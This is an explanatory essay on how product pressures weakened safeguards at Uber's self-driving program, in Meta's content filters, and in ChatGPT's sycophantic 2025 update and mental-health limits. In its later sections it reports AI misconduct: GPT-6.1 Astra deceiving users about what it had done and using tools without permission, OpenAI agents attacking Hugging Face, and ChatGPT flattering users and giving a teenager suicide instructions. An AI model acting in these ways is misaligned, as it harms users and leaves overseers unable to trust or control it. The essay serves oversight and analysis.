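Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, criticized Uber's design but accepted part of the reasoning. In *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, he wrote that a very short delay was probably a good idea, because human drivers also move a foot to the brake and then realize that the object ahead is a plastic bag. But he called a full second "way too much" and said it made no sense to refuse to brake at all when a situation required more than 0.7 g. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought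 them down*, he suggested making the threshold depend on whether another vehicle was close behind, since a car with nobody behind it can brake for a false alarm at little risk.

The NTSB similarly said that briefly suppressing a maneuver may be reasonable in a system still under development. But Uber had delayed the brakes, ruled out braking to soften an impact and disabled Volvo's system. The NTSB objected to the combination, which left almost everything to the operator in an emergency.

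### Why the operator did not cover the gap

Having a human operator can justify a weaker automatic safeguard only if the operator is watching and has time to act. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up only about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The software had already begun to suppress braking by then, but its alert did not sound for another 0.8 seconds. A one-second pause for the operator to take over could have helped only an operator who was already watching the road.

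Vasquez broke a clear rule against using a phone, but such inattention is predictable. The NTSB calls it automation complacency. People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Human reviewers can similarly slip into approving almost everything an AI agent proposes. Better automation can therefore make human monitoring worse, and a company cannot assume that someone who performs well in training will stay alert for months.

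Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

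The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The human factors website Visual Expert criticizes the statement of cause for omitting the driving system itself, which misidentified Herzberg and then waited another second before warning the operator. The criticism of the wording is fair, but the NTSB discussed both failures at length elsewhere in its report.

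### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made the task simple enough for one person and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

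The second person could have spotted a hazard, and would probably have made it harder for the driver to watch television. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October 2017. If Business Insider's dates are correct, the engineers restricted emergency maneuvers the following month, making the car more dependent on its operator just after Uber had removed the person who could have kept them alert.

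No one at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group worked solely on assessing the risks of road testing. The head of operations was also the safety manager, but had no background in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says the group had a technical system safety team but no operational safety division or formal safety plan. One engineer told Business Insider that teams did not always know when another team had disabled a feature. Each change had a plausible explanation, but Uber had no reliable process for judging the changes together.

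Days before the crash, an operations manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Miller warned that the cars were routinely in accidents and urged the group to build a culture "rooted in safety".

### Reports of pressure before a demonstration

The claim that Uber weakened emergency braking to impress its chief executive comes from the press. The final NTSB report does not mention a planned demonstration or give passenger comfort as a reason for suppressing the brakes. It says only that in ordinary driving the software adjusted steering and speed to keep the car moving smoothly.

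Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and viewed internal documents. It reported plans to give Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, a ride around April 2018 and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year. Some interviewees believed the group's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close it. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Two days later, the engineers sent their email about suppressing emergency maneuvers.

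The timing is suggestive, but the email gave safety as the reason, and an employee said only that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. Matousek and Bort went further in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, reporting that the wish to impress Khosrowshahi partly motivated the decision. Streetsblog (2018) relayed a report from the technology news site The Information, in which two anonymous sources said Uber had "tuned" emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects.

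The program was under commercial pressure. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones. Uber later admitted that its measures of progress, which included miles driven without human help, had created "perverse incentives", since an operator might hesitate to take over if doing so would worsen the figures. This does not prove that commercial pressure led the engineers to restrict the brakes, because fear of false alarms and the wish for a smooth ride would have led them to the same design.

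### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, kept to 25 mph instead of 45, and put two people in every car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also removed action suppression, after first shortening the delay and testing the effect. It let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which system had priority.

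In a simulation of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. This shows that better software can reduce the need for the trade-off, but not that the delay had been unnecessary, because Uber had improved the software at the same time and was testing at much lower speeds.

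The company also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

### Reporting crashes

When the NTSB finished its investigation, developers testing automated vehicles could submit safety reports to the federal government voluntarily. Only 16 had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require and evaluate these reports.

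NHTSA instead began requiring crash reports in June 2021, under its Standing General Order 2021-01. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company must still report a crash if the operator grabbed the wheel at the last moment, as Vasquez did. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any that kill someone or involve a pedestrian. The order does not require companies to report weakening a safeguard if no crash follows.

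California had gone further by 2019, requiring companies to report each year how often the operator or the software disengaged the driving system. But the NTSB noted a criticism by the researchers Koopman and Osyk that this requirement could backfire, because a developer could improve its figures by raising the threshold at which the system hands control back to the operator, leaving the car to drive itself in more dangerous situations.

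## Meta, 2025: higher confidence required before automated filters act

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in advance that it would let more harmful posts through in order to remove fewer harmless ones, whereas Uber's reasons for holding back its brakes emerged mainly through a crash investigation. Meta has since published figures relevant to both kinds of error. It was responding to complaints about wrongful removals, and probably to politics, not trying to improve uptime. Among the technical pressures on safeguards, the case is therefore evidence only about false positives.

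### What Meta changed

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the changes in a video titled *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. Meta's automated filters had previously scanned posts for any violation of its rules. They would now focus on illegal material and severe violations, and Meta would wait for a user to report a lesser violation before acting on it. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. Zuckerberg called this "a tradeoff", saying Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer posts and accounts belonging to innocent people.

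A moderation filter's confidence is typically its estimate of how likely a post is to break a rule. If the threshold for removal rises from 80% to 90%, a post that scores 85% now stays up unless someone reports it or a human reviewer steps in. If the scores are accurate, 85 of every 100 such posts break the rules, so the higher threshold leaves up 85 violations to protect 15 harmless posts. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is more than five times as bad as a missed violation, which may be true for mild insults but is hard to believe for death threats.

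Besides raising thresholds, Meta sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, and it gave some classifiers additional signals, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It also audited its automated systems and switched off the ones that made too many mistakes while it worked to improve them. Teenagers kept more of the old protection, since Meta still hides bullying from them without waiting for a report.

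The same announcement loosened the rules themselves on topics such as immigration and gender, replaced fact-checkers in the US with notes written by users, and brought political posts back into people's recommendations. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the effect of the filter change is hard to isolate.

### Wrongful removals and political pressure

Wrongful removals did real harm. In December 2024, Meta removed millions of items a day, not counting its action against large spam attacks, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, or hundreds of thousands a day. In one case, Meta took down a drag artist's video because it contained a slur, although the artist was using the word self-referentially, which the rules allow. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, describes the case in a summary of its rulings,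 *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The Board noted that such errors can damage people's livelihoods as well as their freedom of expression.

The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, and cited a report from the same week that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF said it generally supports moves toward free expression, whatever the political motive. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not just to contested topics in US politics.

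The change also had an apparent political motive. Zuckerberg announced it 13 days before Donald Trump returned to office, called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point", and promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, described Meta as repositioning itself for the new presidency, with executives who had moved quickly since the election to repair relations with conservatives. Index on Censorship's *Will Meta's changes to content moderation work?* (2025) applauded the general aim of freer expression but asked whether Meta was after political gain.

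Each explanation is probably true of a different part of the package. Politics best explains the timing and the new rules on immigration and gender, which don't make filters more accurate. But if one or two removals in ten were wrong, Meta would have had a reason to raise its thresholds whoever won the election.

### How Meta measures the two errors

Meta checks samples of the content it has acted on and estimates what share broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this share as the precision of its enforcement, which corresponds to the share of correct blocks in the chatbot example. Meta also estimates the total number of false positives. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that this total rises when the company removes more content, even if precision stays the same. So a company that removes less content will have fewer false positives even if its precision doesn't improve.

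Meta measures missed harm by prevalence, the share of content views that contain violating material. A prevalence of 0.07% means that seven in every 10,000 views were of violating content. Facebook (2019) compared the method to testing air quality. Reviewers examine a sample of views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Prevalence includes violations that nobody detected, those that Meta wrongly left up, and those that people saw before Meta removed them.

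Random sampling works much better here than it would for the invented chatbot, because missed violations are far more common. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a reviewer finds about one violation in every 1,400 views.

### The figures before and after

The figures below come from Meta's own reports, which it published quarterly in 2025 and now publishes every six months. Both prevalence columns are for Facebook.

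| Period | Enforcement mistakes | Bullying and harassment | Violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One or two in ten removals | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% on a weekly basis | Largely unchanged | Rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
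| Q3 2025 | About one in ten removals worldwide | Rose | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief doubling caused by a bug | Largely unchanged | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | Largely unchanged | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

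Removals fell steeply at first. Particle.news' *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* put the total at nearly 2.4 billion items in the last quarter of 2024 and about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Much of the drop was in spam rather than political speech. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that spam removals halved, from 730 million to 366 million, which would account for nearly half of the overall decline. Meta also removed only 3.4 million items for hateful conduct, the fewest since 2018.

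The digital rights organization SMEX argued that Meta was making fewer mistakes largely because it was looking for fewer violations. This is at least partly right. If US removals fell by a third, as total removals did, mistakes would have fallen by a third even with no gain in accuracy. Mistakes would then have halved if the error rate also fell by a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the total includes spam attacks that Meta left out of its December estimate of mistakes.

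The later precision figures also suggest a modest gain in accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, near the better end of the range Meta had estimated for December 2024. According to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta still counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total.

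The measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. The best evidence that the new approach to filtering contributed is in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), where the company attributed that quarter's rise to the changes it had made to reduce mistakes. It said it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

The rest of the rise is harder to interpret. Meta attributed the third-quarter increase to reviewers labeling samples differently. This explanation is plausible, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had attributed an earlier rise in violent content to better labeling, well before the policy changed. But if it is correct, the figures from before and after the third quarter of 2025 are not comparable. There may be a second break in the data in 2026, since *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)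 announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onward.

Meta has also used large language models to close gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026. The prevalence of nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while overall precision stayed at around 91%. As with Anthropic's newer classifiers, better detection seems to have eased the trade-off between missed harm and mistaken enforcement.

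### What the averages hide

Prevalence is an average over all views, so it barely reflects harm to a few people. An abusive message seen only by its target counts as one view among billions. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that the bullying figure also covers only cases that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of the context, which would probably exclude a cruel nickname that only a victim's classmates understand.

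Both measures also depend on what the rules forbid. When Meta loosened its rules, some posts that had counted as hateful stopped counting, so people could see more of them without any rise in prevalence. For the same reason, a removal that was correct in 2024 could count as a mistake in 2025.

Waiting for reports moves some enforcement work to users, often the people under attack. Somebody also has to see a post before Meta acts on it, and in a private group whose members all share a prejudice, there may be nobody who would report a hateful one. Social Media Today noted that in the second quarter of 2025, Meta took much less action against bullying and found less of it before users complained. The new policy was designed to reduce early detection, so the drop in early detection doesn't prove that bullying increased.

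Three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, surveyed 7,000 users who belong to groups that Meta's rules protect. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened 'Hateful Conduct' Policy* reports that most had felt less safe on Meta's platforms since January. The organizers were campaigning to restore the old protections, and the survey measured how safe users felt rather than how many harmful posts appeared. In UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, they asked Meta to hire an independent party to measure the effects. That request is still reasonable, because Meta produces all the official figures itself.

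### Abuse of members of Congress

The most detailed outside study comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. As The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported, CCDH analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

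Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not risen in 2025, according to WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). Both claims can be true because people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and 5,800 additional threats against politicians would not visibly change an average on that scale.

CCDH used AI models to label the comments, with an accuracy of about 79%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Labeling errors would affect both periods, so they are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. Meta's decision to show people more political content is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it would bring more comments of every kind to politicians' pages. Explicit calls for murder would presumably count as severe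 violations, which the filters were still supposed to look for. The higher threshold may have let more of these calls through, or people may have posted more of them.

A smaller study by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had the same problem. It covered 337,763 comments posted on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. A letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) cited a fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment of their Jewish colleagues on Facebook. But The Jerusalem Post reported that daily comments of all kinds had increased significantly from 4 February, so busier pages explain some of the rise.

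### The Oversight Board's criticism

In April 2025, the Oversight Board issued its first decisions since the announcement. It upheld Meta's choice to leave up several offensive posts about gender identity and apartheid. But its main complaint was that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had not said publicly whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights.

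The Board asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries with armed conflicts or other recent crises. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, but the early figures on reduced mistakes covered only the United States.

The older filters had also missed serious violations. The Board ordered Meta to take down three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of summer 2024, months before Zuckerberg's announcement. One of the Board's 17 recommendations was that Meta assess how its new rules on hateful conduct affect groups such as immigrants and LGBTQ+ people, and update the Board every six months.

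## ChatGPT, 2025–2026: a withdrawn update and eased mental-health limits

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite some of its testers' doubts. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. In the following months the company added limits to make ChatGPT more cautious with people in mental distress, then announced it would relax many of those limits because they made the chatbot less enjoyable for everyone else.

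Meta had been responding to wrongful removals. At OpenAI, the pressure came from how much users liked ChatGPT's replies and how often they came back, neither of which measures reliability.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and reports several things that OpenAI left out.

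### What changed in training

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wanted the new version to make better use of user feedback, remember more about each user and draw on fresher data.

OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its May account, OpenAI said the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

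An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Once their share exceeds one third, training pushes the model toward flattery. Two changes that each added a fifth to that share, starting from zero, would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would bring it to two fifths and favor flattery. OpenAI did not give the real weights, but it said that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

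### What the launch checks found

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and chose the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to small groups of users, and one version, known internally as HH, stood out.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
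| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly "off" |
| Sycophancy test | | None in the launch process |

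Only the expert testers' review, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", produced a warning. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, HH, citing the positive response of users who had tried it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery. User ratings had helped train the model to flatter, and OpenAI then used ratings again to judge the update, so flattering replies that earned a thumbs-up counted in its favor both times. The dashboard in the invented chatbot example had a similar defect, since it recorded answers to harmful requests as successes.

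OpenAI used its safety tests mostly to check whether malicious users could get dangerous help, not whether the model was sycophantic, which puts sincere users most at risk. It also had tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

### How OpenAI withdrew the update

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

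By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched models. Concern for reliability therefore affected the outcome only by slowing the withdrawal slightly.

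Google's advice to roll back first depends on the old version having worked properly. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same problem.

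Complaints are a good way to detect flattery that users find ridiculous, but not flattery that they believe. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These users were delighted, and a satisfaction survey would have recorded their messages as praise. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

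### New rules for launches

In May, OpenAI promised to reverse its April approach by treating problems with a model's behavior, including deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (A/B testing compares two versions on real users).

The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to feedback from testers who converse with a model, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. It had not announced HH in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would now explain even small updates and list their known limitations.

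These commitments are substantial, but they do not explain how the rule would work in practice. An error budget policy sets the number that triggers a freeze and specifies who settles disputes. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's impression must be to block a launch, who could make that decision, or whether decisions to overrule testers would be recorded. A product manager with excellent trial results could still argue that a tester's unease was too vague to block a launch.

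### The May account as an incident review

Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the April account "relatively thin", compared the May one to a good postmortem of an outage. The comparison is fair. The incident met two of Google's usual triggers for a postmortem, since OpenAI had to reverse a release and users noticed the problem before monitoring detected it. OpenAI gave a timeline, explained its training and testing in unusual detail, admitted a bad decision and blamed no individual.

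OpenAI's account is less satisfactory on engagement. It lists "usage patterns" among the things that user trials measure, but reports only that the trial users seemed to like HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT. OpenAI says it misread its users' approval, but by the employees' account it also had a commercial reason to read it that way.

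The two versions also differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem before the launch. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, OpenAI needed better rules for acting on warnings at least as much as it needed a new test. A test would have been easy to find, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

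OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses" and did not mention that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many conversations HH had affected or whether anyone had come to harm, although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. None of the promised improvements has a deadline or a named owner, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI made them.

### Tighter limits in 2025

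The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, so the cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused one, but they made the risk hard to dismiss.

OpenAI also had research suggesting that heavy use could be a warning sign. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use it more. Still, a rise in daily use is ambiguous, since some of the most engaged users may be the worst off.

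OpenAI tightened its safeguards in several steps. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. An October update was meant to better recognize distress and calm the conversation. OpenAI also began to suggest breaks during long sessions, search conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and alert parents if a child appeared to be planning self-harm.

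Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

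### Altman's announcement of October 2025

Some users found the safer model colder and felt they had lost a friend. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as acknowledging that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said that because the company had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

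SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) connected the change to complaints that the chatbot had lost some of its charm. Altman also promised that erotica would be available to verified adults in December. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a bill to ban AI companions for minors at the time. According to Sherwood News, Hawley asked Altman in reply whether "pretty restrictive" described a chatbot that had been recommending that children kill themselves.

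The uproar over erotica led Altman to post a clarification, according to Marketing AI Institute. He wrote that OpenAI was not loosening any policy on mental health and would treat people in crisis very differently from other users. This is hard to reconcile with his first post, unless he meant that the company would keep its protections for people in distress and remove their side effects for everyone else.

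In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. If a restriction applies to all users, nearly everyone it affects shows neither sign, and nearly all the complaints will come from them, however well it protects the rest. But 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. A service with a 99.9% target could fail 0.07% of its requests and still be within its error budget.

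The percentages measure the condition of the users, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies, so we can't use them to judge whether Altman was right that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. The independent tests of GPT-5 are better evidence, and they support his claim more for short exchanges than for the very long conversations in which people had got into trouble.

### What OpenAI eased

By late November 2025, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly", "candid" or "quirky". If a friendly ChatGPT still challenges delusions, this choice gives most people what they want at little risk. But people who had become attached to the old chatbot would be the most likely to choose the warmest setting, and the menu doesn't identify them. Whether ChatGPT can be warm without being harmful depends on how much of the harm the warmth itself caused.

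OpenAI did not release the erotica in December, the date Altman had promised. In 2021 the company had banned developers from using its models for adult content, after users of a companion app called Replika became emotionally dependent on it. On the day of Altman's first post, OpenAI also announced a council of eight outside experts on well-being and AI. It said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users, so it would get the advice after Altman had made the promise publicly.

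OpenAI has continued to add restrictions for younger users. Its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026.

There is clear evidence that the company wanted more engagement at the time. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman justified the easing by citing the experience of ordinary users, and the memo does not prove that the growth goal caused it. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and told the reporters that it looks at whether people return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

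### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after talking with ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its last messages, gave him practical instructions. He died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the withdrawn update played no part in his death. The default version in his final days was presumably GG, which OpenAI later restored.

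His parents sued in August 2025, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024 to launch ahead of a rival model from Google. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told them not to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 removed suicide from its list of fully prohibited topics. The family argues that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking.

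OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 court reply, it said Adam had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had earlier acknowledged publicly, after the family sued, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

The parties disagree mainly about OpenAI's reasons and about whether its choices caused the death. OpenAI may have instructed the model to stay in the conversation because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. If so, the change corrected an over-refusal. It would still have been dangerous if the model could not be relied on to respond well for hours, which is why the speed of testing matters. None of the allegations involves uptime or latency.

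By the end of November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them the company had made "meaningful improvements" to the reliability of its safeguards in long conversations.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 a launch check at OpenAI did stop a model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

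Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to exceed its authority. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. Cancelling a release only addresses safety after release, since a company can still use an unreleased model internally.

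### Why this check held

In April 2025, the testers who doubted HH could only report an impression, which OpenAI weighed against figures from a user trial. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, did badly on formal tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise to let deception block a launch, although that does not show that the promise was the reason.

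The standard Jain described was partly a comparison with the previous model. This prevents a company from releasing a worse model, but it works only if the previous model was good enough. In 2025 the comparison would have been between HH and GG.

Customers would also hate an agent that lies about whether it finished a job or uses an app without permission, and businesses would soon stop paying for one. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored shelving the model in 2026. People enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so HH did well on measures of approval and engagement. The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that is untrustworthy at work, but weaker evidence that it would hold back one that people loved and that harmed a small number of them.

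Outside pressure had also grown. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other organizations, according to TechSpot, and Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against AI companies that did not slow down. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards. A month later, it would have been difficult to defend releasing a successor that was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions.

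On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before it continues training a model. The paper argues that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, as an aspiration. Such a requirement would apply long before a launch date, when a company has less to lose by stopping.

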